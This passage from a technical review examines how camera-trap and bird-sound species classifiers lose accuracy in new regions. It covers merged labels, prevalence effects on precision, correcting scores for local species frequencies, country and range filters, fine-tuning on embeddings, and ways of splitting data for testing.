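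*BugNet* automates collecting insect photographs from online databases and training classifiers on them. It reports high accuracy on both internet and field images. It also finds that classifiers handle unknown insects better when they are trained on taxonomic levels such as family as well as on species names. A beetle whose species isn't on the model's list can then still be assigned to the right family.

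### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

The largest loss in Alsini's review is a drop from 84.77% accuracy on African images to 16.17% on American ones. These figures come from a test in *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) and are for CLIP Adapter, one of the models the paper compares with its own model, also called WildIng.

CLIP is a general-purpose OpenAI model that, like BioCLIP 2, matches pictures with text, so users can give it the names of animals it was never trained on. An adapter is a small set of extra layers that are trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. Santamaria and colleagues trained the adapter on a version of Snapshot Serengeti with 46 classes and tested it on the 16-class dataset from the 2018 experiment in the American Southwest.

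The figures 84.77 and 16.17 come from sets of photographs with different animals and different numbers of possible answers, so comparing differently trained models on the same photographs is more informative. The table shows the percentage of 17,114 American photographs that each model identified correctly. None of the models was trained on images from the cameras that took these photographs.

| Model | No further training | Trained on Serengeti images | Trained on American images |
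| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, with an adapter if trained | 34.7 | 16.2 | 69.1 |
| Long-CLIP, with an adapter if trained | 37.6 | 18.7 | 69.2 |
| BioCLIP, with an adapter if trained | 14.5 | 8.6 | 63.5 |
| WildCLIP | – | 37.5 | 84.5 |
| WildIng | – | 40.0 | 75.8 |

CLIP with an adapter was 53 points more accurate after training on American images than after training on African ones. Training on African images cut CLIP's accuracy by more than half compared with no adapter training. BioCLIP's 8.6% accuracy was close to the roughly 6% expected from guessing at random among 16 names. Training an adapter on zebras and wildebeest seems to have reduced these models' general ability to tell animals apart.

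The classifiers worked on images cropped around each animal, which removed most of the scenery, so the animals themselves probably account for much of the drop in accuracy. However, lighting, cameras and picture quality also differ between the two collections.

WildIng adds written descriptions to the comparison. A language model writes several short descriptions of each species, and a second model describes the animal in each photograph. WildIng then compares both the photograph and its description with the species descriptions, and averages the two similarities. A description such as "a ringed tail and a dark mask" is meant to stay accurate wherever the picture was taken.

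After training on Serengeti data, WildIng reached 40.0% accuracy. This was only 2.4 points higher than Long-CLIP, the model it builds on, which had no further training. On a second American test set, WildIng's lead was 7.7 points. These gains also depended on which language model wrote the descriptions. The main test used ChatGPT, and when Santamaria and colleagues used three other models instead, accuracy on the 17,114 photographs dropped to between 20% and 23%.

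The second test set comes from cameras that had supplied training images in the 2018 experiment. Both sets of cameras are equally new to a model that was not trained on American images. But all nine such models in the comparison did 3.5 to 11.7 points worse on the 17,114 photographs from cameras that were new in that experiment. Those photographs are probably harder to identify, so unfamiliar scenery may not explain all of the drop that Beery and colleagues found at new cameras.

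### Similar animals helped more than similar forest on Guam

The Guam test, in which a classifier trained on footage from temperate forests beat one trained on footage from African forests, also suggests that the animals in the training footage matter more than the setting. For *Automated methods for processing camera trap video data for distance sampling*, Bak, Camp and colleagues (2025) placed cameras at 39 jungle sites on a US air force base to count Philippine deer and pigs. They used the European and African versions of Zamba, an open-source video classifier, and checked 1,628 videos by hand.

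Neither version had trained on Philippine deer, so the best available answer was a similar-looking animal, the roe deer in the European model and the duiker, a small antelope, in the African model.

The African model's mistakes were mostly missed animals. When it reported a deer or a pig, it was right at least 94% of the time, slightly more often than the European model. But when the cameras faced south, it found only half of the pig videos, compared with 87.7% for the European model. The European model was also better at recognising blank videos, which fits the idea that familiar vegetation helps a model tell an animal from its background more than it helps name the species.

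The European model was first trained on 250,000 videos of African animals and vegetation, as the African model, and then on about 13,000 German videos, so the comparison isn't purely temperate against tropical. The result better supports the idea that a small amount of extra training on similar-looking animals can help a lot than the idea that tropical training is unnecessary.

A look-alike species' label also works unusually well on Guam. Bak and colleagues were looking for only one deer species, so they could read every "roe deer" label as "Philippine deer". In a forest with four deer species, the same label could mean any of them.

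### One label for several species

Developers sometimes deliberately merge similar species. Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, built a classifier for King Island, off Tasmania, from 3,854 labelled images. The classifier uses the single label "macropod" for Bennett's wallabies and Tasmanian pademelons, as other studies of kangaroos and wallabies have done. Its overall accuracy was 94%. With so few training images, merging sensibly avoids unreliable distinctions, and it suits a manager who wants to know how heavily these animals graze the island. But the merged label can't show whether one species is increasing while the other declines.

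Merging species is a bigger problem when the law treats them differently, as it does red and grey squirrels, which DeepFaune merges. The Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 protects the red squirrel, while releasing a grey one into the wild is an offence in England and Wales.

Fergus describes a contraceptive bait that researchers are developing for grey squirrels, to be delivered by feeders. In woods that also have red squirrels, the proposed feeder weighs each visitor and opens only above 450 grams, which should exclude every red squirrel and admit over 90% of greys. A camera could replace the weight check or add a second one, but only with a classifier that can tell the two species apart.

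Merged records can also hide the arrival of grey squirrels in a wood that has only reds. Grey squirrels can carry squirrelpox, which rarely harms them but usually kills red squirrels. Red squirrels have declined 17 to 25 times faster where the local greys carry the virus than where they don't. If the first grey squirrel is recorded only as "squirrel", nobody has a reason to check the photograph.

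Similarly, a survey that labels animals only as "deer" can't support a lawful cull plan. In England and Wales, the closed season, when culling is illegal, depends on the deer's sex and, for males, on whether it is a roe deer or one of the larger species. Muntjac have no closed season.

Merging species under one label also makes accuracy figures hard to compare. Fergus scored each model twice, once requiring the exact species and once accepting any answer that was right at DeepFaune's level of detail. His test set had three photographs of red squirrels, all from one sequence. DeepFaune's F1 for them was 1.0 when any squirrel label counted and 0 when the label had to be "red squirrel". DeepFaune-UK has separate labels for red and grey squirrels, but it labelled all three photographs grey.

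## Species frequencies, country lists and coarser labels

A classifier can become unreliable in a new region where a species is much rarer than in the old one, even if it has a label for every species there and recognises each one as well as it did before.

### How rarity lowers precision

Precision depends on a species' recall, its prevalence and the classifier's false-positive rate. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of images without the species that the classifier wrongly gives its name. If recall is r and prevalence is p, then out of N images pN show the species, and the classifier finds rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N images don't show it, and the classifier wrongly names it in f(1 − p)N of those. So

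precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 images, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 in every row.

| Prevalence | Images showing the species | Correct labels | False labels | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

At 1% prevalence, more than two in three of the classifier's labels for the species are wrong, although the classifier hasn't changed. Its accuracy at telling whether the species is present rises from 96.4% at 20% prevalence to 97.9%, because images without the species are more common and it is right about them more often. To keep a precision of 92% at 1% prevalence, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, a twenty-fifth of its current rate.

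In practice the false-positive rate changes too, because it depends on which other animals are around. In the invented British wood in the first section, the classifier labelled 4 of 80 red squirrel images and 2 of 900 grey squirrel images "pine marten". Suppose another wood also has 20 marten images, but 900 of red squirrels and 80 of grey squirrels. If the classifier made mistakes at the same rates for each species, it would label about 45 squirrel images "pine marten", and its precision for martens would drop from 62.5% to 18%.

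Models also give animal labels to empty images. Fergus found that DeepFaune-UK did this for 848 of 2,857 empty British images (29.7%), compared with 11.3% for DeepFaune and 7.4% for SpeciesNet. DeepFaune-UK labelled 188 of the empty images "cat". These errors, along with other animals it mistook for cats, reduced its precision for cats to 0.62. Only about one in seven of his test images was empty, so cat records could be even less reliable in a project where moving grass sets off most of the triggers.

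### Correcting scores for local frequencies

If a project knows how common each species is locally, it can correct the scores. By Bayes' rule, the probability that image I shows species s is proportional to P(I | s) × P(s). Here P(I | s) is the probability that species s would produce such an image, and P(s) is the share of images that show s. A classifier's score already includes the species' share of the training images. Dividing by that share removes it, and multiplying by the local share puts the right one in its place:

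new score ∝ old score × local share / training share

Dividing each result by the sum of all the results makes the new scores add up to 1.

Suppose grey squirrels made up 90% of the squirrel images in training, and the classifier now works in a wood where 70% of squirrel images show red squirrels. It gives a blurred photograph a score of 0.80 for grey.

| | Grey squirrel | Red squirrel |
| --- | --- | --- |
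| Classifier's score | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of training images | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share of local images | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Score × local share / training share | 0.27 | 1.40 |
| After rescaling | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The answer changes to red squirrel. The original score for grey, 0.80, was lower than the 0.90 share of grey squirrels in the training data, so the photograph itself was evidence for a red squirrel.

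The derivation assumes that P(I | s) is the same in both places, meaning that each species produces the same kinds of images. Scottish and Irish mountain hares in winter would break this assumption, as would new scenery if the classifier relies on the background. The method therefore corrects for only one kind of domain shift, a change in species frequencies.

It also needs scores that behave like probabilities, so that about 80% of the labels with a score of 0.80 are right, and it needs the training shares the classifier actually learned from. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, trained a classifier for 33 sub-Saharan taxa with a sampler that repeats images of rare species more often. This makes the training shares close to equal, whatever the original image counts were.

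In *Beyond Discrimination*, Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2026) tested how best to combine location with bird sound classifiers' scores. Several species can call in one clip, so for each species separately they calculated the odds, p / (1 − p), that it was present. They multiplied the odds from the sound by the odds from the location, then divided by the odds for the species' average frequency.

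Earlier work multiplied the probabilities from sound and location, which makes the scores too low. If the sound gives 0.9 and the location 0.8, the product is 0.72, lower than either, although both are evidence that the bird is there. Multiplying the odds instead, and dividing by the odds for an average frequency of 0.5, gives 9 × 4 / 1 = 36, or a probability of 0.97.

Sajja and colleagues first calibrated BirdNET's scores with a single adjustment learned from a worldwide dataset, so they needed no local labels. On recordings from 39 Australian sites, the average gap between a score and the share of correct answers at that score was 0.225 without location, 0.326 with plain multiplication and 0.039 with the odds formula. But the top-scoring species was present in 67.5% of clips with plain multiplication and 60.0% with the odds formula. Results from the northeastern United States showed the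 same trade-off. Plain multiplication may therefore be better for picking the most likely species in each clip, but the odds formula is better for getting meaningful probabilities. Adding location didn't make up for poorly calibrated sound scores. When Sajja and colleagues skipped calibration for another classifier, Perch 2.0, the gap stayed above 0.45 with every method.

### Estimating where a species is likely

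Few projects know their local species frequencies before the survey starts, so researchers have built models that estimate them from public sightings. *Visual and Spatial Representation Learning with Applications in Ecology* (Cole, 2023) includes two early examples. In 2019, Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona used a model of where species occur to help an image classifier. In 2023, Cole and colleagues followed it with spatial implicit neural representations (SINR), a single network that learns the ranges of tens of thousands of species from coordinates.

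Google's OCELOT (van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) is a current successor, trained on about 2 billion sightings of 100,000 species and on satellite data about each location. It estimates the fraction of sightings at a place that belong to each species, which the correction formula requires. In a standard test that uses location to help a classifier choose between species, the classifier ranked the right species first 86.4% of the time with OCELOT and 81.9% with the best version of SINR.

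OCELOT performs much worse in places without sightings. Van Merriënboer and colleagues hid whole blocks of land, up to 600 km across, and tested how well the model ranked the hidden places for each species. It scored 0.115 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is low, though 51% better than a version without satellite data. This matters because people often put camera traps in remote places with few sightings.

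The fractions also assume that observers are about equally likely to report any species. People probably report herons more readily than polecats, but a camera on a woodland path may photograph many polecats and no herons. OCELOT doesn't account for seasons or long-term changes in range, and it must be retrained to add a species. Its developers haven't yet tested it on data from real camera-trap or audio projects.

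For birds, *Adaptive Evidence Weighting for Audio-Spatiotemporal Fusion* (2026) combines audio scores with weekly abundance estimates from eBird, a database of volunteers' bird sightings.

### Country and range filters

SpeciesNet uses location more simply, as a yes-or-no filter. Google warns that without a location, the model may predict a kangaroo for an image from England. Users can give it a country code and, for images from the United States, a state. If the highest-scoring species is blocked there, the software replaces it with a broader group that the rules allow, rather than choosing the next most likely species. For the image from England, "kangaroo" might become "mammal".

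The rules mostly follow national borders. An older version of the software supported states only in the US and used coordinates only to work out the state, and the current instructions also mention only US states. One list therefore covers all of Australia, from Queensland's rainforest to Tasmania. Another covers all of Britain, so the filter can't correct a "grey squirrel" label from an island that has only red squirrels.

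The country rules can also be wrong. *Taxonomy geofence update* (agentmorris, 2025), a change to the SpeciesNet code, made the first corrections to them since the model's release, after users reported errors. The corrections took effect only with a later release of the model. Addax Data Science's *SPECIESNET-v4-0-2-A* lists a rules file dated 8 December 2025, and anyone running an older copy still has the old rules.

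BirdNET filters species by coordinates and week of the year. By default, the function that produces the species list, *predict species at location and time*, leaves out any species with a value below 0.03. According to BirdNET's *Creating Your Own Species List*, the range model for version 2.4 learned from the share of eBird checklists that include each species. Where there are too few checklists, it learned from experts' yes-or-no lists instead. Large parts of Africa and Asia have few checklists.

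These values are not reliable local frequencies even where checklists are plentiful. In Chemnitz, Germany, great tits appear on 35% to 99% of checklists, depending on the week, but the model's values stay between 97% and 99% all year. These values are good enough for deciding whether a great tit is plausible, but they would distort the correction formula.

*BirdNET Geomodel V3.0.2* (Kahl, Mauermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer range model that covers 12,012 species, including some mammals, insects, amphibians and reptiles. The BirdNET team recommends the model for people who don't know which birds to expect. For researchers who know their area, the team recommends a list drawn up by local experts, which it says will always do better.

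*A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) reports that BirdNET's strict location filter removed 517 detections of nine species at a zoo in Abu Dhabi, probably captive birds or sounds that weren't birds. If some were captive birds, the filter removed correct identifications. It also kept a few detections of Eurasian wigeon, great bittern and tree pipit, which are unexpected in Abu Dhabi in July. The filter removed nothing at Chirundu, the study's African savanna site, but BirdNET's labels there could still be wrong, because a location filter can't catch confusion between two local species.

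Software faults can also switch a filter off. In BirdNET-Go, an application for running BirdNET, uninstalling another model could leave behind a setting that disabled the range filter without warning. A quick check of the results for species that don't occur in the region would reveal this kind of fault.

### Falling back to a family or "animal"

Google designed SpeciesNet's decision rules, including the fallback to broader labels, mainly to reduce the time people spend reviewing images. If the detector is highly confident that it has found a person or vehicle, that becomes the label. Otherwise, the software labels the image "blank" if the classifier gives "blank" a high score and the detector finds little sign of an animal, or if the "blank" score is above 0.99, whatever the detector finds. Next it applies the country rules, then looks for a broader group with a high enough score. If there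 isn't one, it returns "animal" when the detector is reasonably confident, and "unknown" when it isn't.

Suppose the scores for a photograph are 0.40 for roe deer, 0.25 for fallow deer, 0.10 for red deer, 0.15 for wild boar and 0.10 for sheep, and the threshold is 0.65. No species reaches it, but the three deer scores add up to 0.75, so the label becomes "cervidae family" (the deer family). That label would be correct even if the animal were a muntjac and the model had no muntjac label. But if the classifier gave roe deer 0.84, as in the invented muntjac example in the previous section, it would return roe deer, the wrong species, instead of falling back to the family label.

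Local knowledge can sometimes turn a broad label back into a species. The "pig family" label from Queensland is as good as a species name, because feral pigs are the only wild pigs in Australia. In much of Africa, "bovidae family" could mean a buffalo, a goat or any of dozens of antelopes, so a ranger who wants buffalo alerts can't use it. SpeciesNet named a species in only 57% of images in Fergus's test in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, even with the country filter on. Some of its broader labels there were wrong, such as "cervidae family" for antelopes, although deer aren't native to any of the three countries. Leaving out vaguely labelled images can bias estimates of occupancy, the proportion of sites where a species is present.

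### Vagrants, invaders and poorly recorded places

Location helps most with species that normally live in an area and least with animals found outside their expected range. Suppose a species makes up 1 in 1,000 training images but 1 in 100,000 local ones, and the other species' shares stay about the same. The frequency correction divides its score by 100 and then rescales all the scores to sum to 1, so a clear photograph that scored 0.99 ends up at about 0.50. If the local share is zero, the corrected score is zero, whatever the photograph shows.

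How often this matters depends partly on how accurate the range maps are. *Combining camera trap surveys and IUCN range maps to improve knowledge of species distributions* (Chen, Granados and colleagues, 2024) compared maps from the International Union for Conservation of Nature with 80 camera-trap surveys of 510 mammal species. Only 4% of the species occurrences recorded by the cameras were outside the mapped ranges, so a filter based on these maps would rarely remove a resident mammal. However, the cameras found only 39% of the species that the maps predicted. They probably missed some of the others, and 85% of these mismatches were within 200 km of the edge of a range. Still, a map-based filter probably lets through many labels for species that aren't there.

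The 4% figure is less informative about vagrants because Chen and colleagues removed questionable records, some of which may have been real, and the definition used for the maps deliberately excludes vagrants.

Invasive species are a more serious problem, because managers most need to know about their first appearance. Range models learn from past sightings, and someone has to update country rules when a species arrives, so both can exclude a new arrival. Range models can also miss resident species in places with few observers. BirdNET's *Interactive Demo* warns that its predictions may omit species in deserts and the remote tropics, and that the model should not be the sole basis for conservation decisions.

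SpeciesNet's output file partly solves this problem by keeping the classifier's five highest-scoring labels from before the country filter, with their scores, alongside the final label. Project staff concerned about a particular invasive species can search those labels for its name and have someone check each matching image, although most matches will probably be false.

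## Bird sound classifiers in new regions

A location filter can remove an implausible bird from the results, but it can't recover a call that the classifier missed. Sound classifiers miss many calls in the field, partly because most of their training recordings sound different from what a field recorder picks up.

### How a network scores a clip

In *Domain-specific neural networks improve automated bird sound recognition*, Lauha, Somervuo and colleagues (2022) built a small classifier that follows the usual steps. For each 3-second window of a recording, the software makes a spectrogram, in this case a grid of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands at 129 moments. A cuckoo's call appears as two short bars near the bottom of the grid, and a goldcrest's song as fine strokes near the top. Four layers of the network detect such patterns, and two more turn them into one score per species.

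Several birds often sing at once, so Lauha and colleagues replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns each species' raw score z into a separate value between 0 and 1. Three species singing together can then all score high, and a clip of wind can score close to 0 for every species.

### Close recordings and distant birds

Training clips come mostly from Xeno-canto and the Macaulay Library, two large collections of recordings that birdwatchers and scientists upload. *Impact of transfer learning methods and dataset characteristics on generalization* (Ghani, Kalkman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the recordist is usually trying to capture one bird as clearly as possible. An unattended recorder picks up any animal calling nearby, from any direction. Distance makes a call quieter, weakens its high frequencies and adds echoes.

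*Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pérez-Granados played the calls of three species to recorders 10 to 150 metres away. BirdNET's mean recall was 92.2% up to 50 metres and 34.9% beyond that. A circle with a radius of 150 metres has nine times the area of one with a radius of 50 metres, so if birds were spread evenly around a recorder, most would be more than 50 metres away. If the two averages also held across each zone, BirdNET would detect about 41% of the calls.

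Background noise is also harder to remove from sound than from photographs. Cropping a photograph removes most of the scenery, but the sound of rain or insects can occupy the same part of the spectrogram as the bird's call. At a savanna site in Zimbabwe, for example, insects called at 7 to 9 kHz, while most of the birds' sound was between 2 and 8 kHz. The recorder there also stored nothing above 12 kHz, so it lost any higher-pitched part of a call.

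Incomplete labels are another problem. A recordist who uploads a warbler's song often doesn't mention the chaffinch behind it, so the network learns from a recording of a chaffinch that is labelled as having none. Lauha and colleagues suggest this is why BirdNET missed a chaffinch in one of their Finnish examples. When Ghani and colleagues added the background labels available on Xeno-canto, recall on dawn recordings from Germany rose from 0.14 to 0.45, while precision fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

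Songs can also vary between populations of a species. Cortés-Parra, Hortúa and Ríos-Orjuela (2026), in *The evolutionary structure of acoustic learnability*, found that their classifier for South American birds did slightly worse on species with large ranges, which is consistent with regional dialects. However, range size explained only about 2% of the differences in performance between species. Widespread birds also tend to be recorded by more people, with more varied equipment, which could produce the same pattern.

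### Finnish training in the German Alps

Lauha and colleagues tested how far the benefit of local training extends. They trained a base model on 1,000 Macaulay Library clips for each of 101 species found in Finland. They then kept the pattern-finding layers fixed and retrained the last two layers on 13,898 labelled clips from unattended recorders in southern Finland. These clips covered 72 of the species, and the team reused library recordings for the other 29.

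The first test used 2,039 ten-second clips from the same Finnish recording project. The second used 2,318 two-minute recordings from 215 sites in Berchtesgaden National Park, in the German Alps. The measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with the species scores higher than a randomly chosen clip without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

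| Model | Mean AUC in southern Finland, 43 species |
| --- | --- |
| BirdNET-Analyzer | 0.830 |
| BirdNET-Lite | 0.835 |
| Base model | 0.862 |
| Base model after Finnish fine-tuning | 0.903 |

In Germany, the fine-tuned model did no better than the base model on the 37 species tested, and neither beat BirdNET-Lite. BirdNET-Analyzer did better than the others on most species but very badly on a few.

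The German recordings also came from unattended recorders, so fine-tuning should have helped there too if it had mainly taught the model what distant birds sound like. Lauha and colleagues think the model instead learned the background sounds of southern Finland, and perhaps the local versions of some songs, but the experiment can't separate the two. The base model had some local exposure too, because its training clips had background noise from the Finnish project mixed in.

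As few as 50 to 100 local clips per species could improve a model significantly. With several hundred, a model trained only on Finnish clips did as well as one first trained on the library recordings. Starting from a broader model therefore matters most for rare species, which seldom have that many local clips.

### BirdNET and Perch around the world

Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues (2026), in *A global assessment of BirdNET performance*, tested BirdNET on 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites, in which local experts had identified 1,020 species. Precision was similar on every continent, between 0.57 and 0.71, while recall ranged from 0.24 to 0.52. The team also measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which combines precision and recall over all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. PR AUC was 0.16 to 0.23 for North America, Oceania and Europe, 0.13 for Central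 and South America, and 0.03 to 0.04 for Africa and Asia.

Areas as low as 0.03 are hard to reconcile with the precision and recall figures unless the study averaged them differently, so the ranking of the continents is more informative than the exact values. That ranking probably reflects the training data, since the British Ornithologists' Union's *Optimizing BirdNET* notes that BirdNET does better where the public libraries hold more recordings.

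Good settings can also differ between regions. *Optimization of passive acoustic bird surveys*, which used the same 4,224 recordings, found that a threshold of 0.1 to 0.3 worked best for finding individual calls and about 0.5 for listing the species present. The effect of BirdNET's sensitivity setting varied by region. *Living Together, Singing Together*, a study of three tropical American songbirds, advises rechecking its thresholds before using them elsewhere. It found no suitable threshold for one of the three species.

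An earlier study reported better results in the tropics. Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights*, ran BirdNET on 152,376 hours of recordings from Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil. For each species in each country, they listened to 50 detections and set a separate confidence threshold. Precision then exceeded 90% for all 19 species tested in Costa Rica and 14 of 16 in Brazil, compared with 43 of 57 in Norway.

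De Araújo (2024) replied to that study in *We must not fool ourselves*, pointing out how few tropical species it tested. Sethi and colleagues included only species that BirdNET had reported more than 50 times with a score above 0.8, so the test left out any bird that BirdNET usually missed. They didn't measure recall, which would have been impractical with so many recordings. The study supports using BirdNET for some common tropical birds but doesn't show that BirdNET can list the birds in a tropical forest.

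The most useful evidence on Perch, Google's sound model, comes from BirdSet, a public benchmark of fully labelled field recordings from seven places. *MetaPerch* (2026) reports that Perch 2.0 has an AUC of 0.973 in Sapsucker Woods, in New York State, 0.953 in Colombia and Costa Rica, 0.912 in Hawaii and 0.786 in the Amazon basin. The first version of Perch scored 0.70 in the Amazon, so newer models have improved there but still do worse than in the other three regions. BirdSet has no recordings from Africa or Asia, where BirdNET did worst.

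These AUCs aren't comparable with BirdNET's much lower PR AUCs. AUC doesn't depend on how rare a species is, so it can be high even when most of the classifier's labels for a rare bird are wrong.

Even telling birds from other sounds, without identifying species, can get harder in a new landscape. *A strongly annotated passive acoustic dataset for tropical bird monitoring* (2026) tested a network for this task on each of five parts of a Colombian dataset. Its F1 was 0.72 to 0.74 on four parts and 0.65 on the fifth, which came from the Caribbean lowlands, far from the Andean and Amazonian sites. Precision there was only 0.53, so nearly half of the sounds it labelled as birds were something else.

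### A Puerto Rican model in Zimbabwe

*A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, from October 2026, reports that a model trained on 1,216 labelled calls from 24 kinds of birds and frogs in Puerto Rico did not transfer to a savanna site in Zimbabwe. The model's median top score was 0.82 on Puerto Rican recordings kept out of training, but 0.19 on 720 ten-second clips from the Zimbabwean site. Only 0.1% of those clips scored above 0.5.

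None of the 24 species lives in that part of Zimbabwe, so the model had no correct answer to give and the test couldn't measure its accuracy. Low scores were the best possible result, and a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected nearly every clip. The test shows that a label list from one region is useless in another with different species. It doesn't show what happens when the species are the same but the surroundings differ, which Lauha and colleagues tested.

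BirdNET, which the study then used in Zimbabwe, doesn't always give such a clear warning. At the zoo in Abu Dhabi, the location filter removed 517 detections, 466 of which BirdNET had labelled as tawny owls, with scores as high as 0.999. In Zimbabwe, BirdNET found 62 species at a threshold of 0.1, 21 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. No expert has yet checked these detections, so nobody knows which count is most accurate.

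*DeepForestSound* (2026) presents a detector for African forests and tests it in Uganda's Kibale National Park. BirdNET has no labels for the other animals the detector targets, so the paper could compare the two only on birds.

### A regional classifier for South America

A model trained only on a region's own birds avoids many of these problems. Cortés-Parra and colleagues trained one for 667 species of northern South America, using Xeno-canto recordings with the top quality rating. They compared it with BirdNET on 11,695 recordings kept out of their training set, covering the 664 species that both models can identify. The regional model identified 95.7% of the recordings correctly and BirdNET 90.3%. The regional model's errors were also easier to spot from its scores, because its wrong answers had a median score of 0.32, compared with 0.63 for BirdNET.

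BirdNET may have trained on some of the test recordings, which would inflate its result. The regional model had a different advantage, because its training and test recordings came from the same collection and met the same quality standard. Both models also worked with clear recordings of a known bird, so the five-point lead is weak evidence of how they would compare on distant, overlapping calls in a rainforest.

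### Training a small classifier on a global model's features

A project can build a local classifier without training a whole network. Just before BirdNET calculates its species scores, it reduces each 3-second clip to 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Similar sounds tend to produce similar embeddings. To tell thousands of bird species apart, the network had to learn features such as pitch, rhythm and the shape of a note, which also help to describe species that were not in its training data.

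A small classifier can then learn to recognise a species from its embeddings. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄ + b))

Training adjusts only these 1,025 values per species and leaves BirdNET unchanged. This takes little computing power and far fewer labelled clips than training a network from scratch.

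In the Puerto Rican test, logistic regression on BirdNET's embeddings had a macro-F1 of 0.750, compared with 0.738 and 0.737 for two image networks fine-tuned on spectrograms. The differences are within the variation between test runs, but the logistic regression needed no graphics processor for training. The study put all the calls from each recording in either the training set or the test set. In a separate check with another model, splitting short sound fragments at random raised the apparent accuracy from 0.41 to 0.70, because pieces of the same call ended up in both sets.

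In *Needle in a haystack*, Allen-Ankins, Roe and Schwarzkopf (2026) searched for 74 threatened species in over 2 million hours of recordings from 63 Australian sites. For birds on BirdNET's list, they checked its detections. For frogs, mammals and the remaining birds, they took one to four example calls per species and looked for the clips with the closest BirdNET embeddings. They found 41 of the 74 species, including frogs and mammals, although BirdNET was trained almost entirely on birds.

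Allen-Ankins and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the clips they had checked. For 23 species that BirdNET already covered, the new classifiers' PR AUC was on average 0.171 higher than BirdNET's (95% confidence interval 0.101 to 0.285). But BirdNET had already flagged all the clips for those species, so the comparison measures how well the new classifiers remove its false alarms and leaves out the calls it missed. They also split the clips 70:30 without reporting any held-out sites, so the gain at a new site could be smaller.

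### When further training helps and when it harms

Ghani and colleagues compared several ways of building a European bird classifier from an existing model. In shallow fine-tuning, they trained only a new final layer on BirdNET's embeddings. In deep fine-tuning, they adjusted every layer of PaSST and PSLA, two networks first trained on general audio from YouTube. In knowledge distillation, they trained a new network to reproduce BirdNET's scores as well as the correct labels.

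The classifiers were trained on Xeno-canto recordings and tested on other Xeno-canto recordings, recordings from the website Observation.org, and 236 dawn recordings from Germany, mostly made with smartphones. The dawn test used versions of the models that can identify several species at once.

| Model | Xeno-canto, F1 | Observation.org, F1 | Dawn recordings, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaSST, distilled from BirdNET | 0.704 | 0.49 | 0.792 |
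| PaSST, deep fine-tuning | 0.679 | 0.45 | 0.794 |
| BirdNET, shallow fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.52 | 0.836 |
| PSLA, deep fine-tuning | 0.632 | 0.42 | 0.768 |

The distilled network did best on recordings like those it had trained on, but BirdNET with a new final layer did best on the other two sets. Ghani and colleagues think this is because shallow fine-tuning can change so little of the model that it has less opportunity to fit the peculiarities of Xeno-canto. They didn't try deep fine-tuning on BirdNET, so its earlier training on birds could also explain the result. Shallow fine-tuning also depends on suitable features. When they trained a new final layer on PSLA's general audio features, the mean average precision was only 0.03, compared with 0.68 for BirdNET on the same Xeno-canto test.

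In *Foundation Models for Bioacoustics*, Schwinger, Vali Zadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a new final layer in more regions. They used the first version of Perch and excluded BirdNET because it had already been trained on BirdSet's test recordings. For each of BirdSet's seven locations, they trained a new final layer on Xeno-canto clips of the local species. They compared it with unmodified Perch, counting only Perch's scores for those species, which amounts to giving it a perfect local species list.

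The new layer raised the average AUC from 0.839 to 0.856. The gain was largest in California's High Sierra, from 0.863 to 0.914, and small in the Amazon basin, from 0.705 to 0.721. In Hawaii, AUC fell slightly, from 0.762 to 0.753. Hawaii had the fewest training clips of the seven places, 3,626 for 25 species, so the new layer may have had too little training data. All the training clips came from Xeno-canto rather than local field recordings, so the new layers could not learn the background sounds that seem to have helped in Finland.

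## How to test a model for a new region

A published accuracy figure measures how well a model did on images its developers kept out of training. How well that figure predicts accuracy in a new region depends on the test images, which can be near-copies of the training images or photographs from another country.

### Ways of splitting the data

Camera-trap images come in groups. A camera usually takes several frames per trigger, the same fox may set it off four times in ten minutes, and every image from that camera has the same background. If developers hold out single images, the score mostly measures accuracy on groups that also appear in the training data. To measure accuracy on new groups, they can hold out whole groups instead.

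| Held out of training | Question the score answers | What test and training images still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random images | Can the model label more frames of the same visits? | Bursts, visits, cameras, season and region |
| Whole bursts or visits | Can it label new visits to the same cameras? | Cameras, season and region |
| A later period | Will it stay accurate if the cameras stay in place? | Cameras and region |
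| Whole cameras | Will it work if the project moves a camera? | Region, and often season and equipment |
| Whole regions | Will it work where it has no training images? | Sometimes equipment and species |

A reserve that plans to leave its cameras in place for ten years needs the later-period test, which Jeon and colleagues used. An agency that moves its cameras every summer needs a test on images from cameras that were not used in training. Anyone using a model in a country that supplied none of its training images needs a test that holds out a whole region from training.

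Random splits are the least useful because camera traps often take photographs in bursts. Suppose a camera takes five frames per trigger and the developers randomly assign 90% of all images to training. A test image then has a near-copy in training unless the other four frames of its burst also went to the test set, and the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A model that had only memorised its training images would do well, because it could match nearly every test image to a photograph of the same animal taken within seconds of it.

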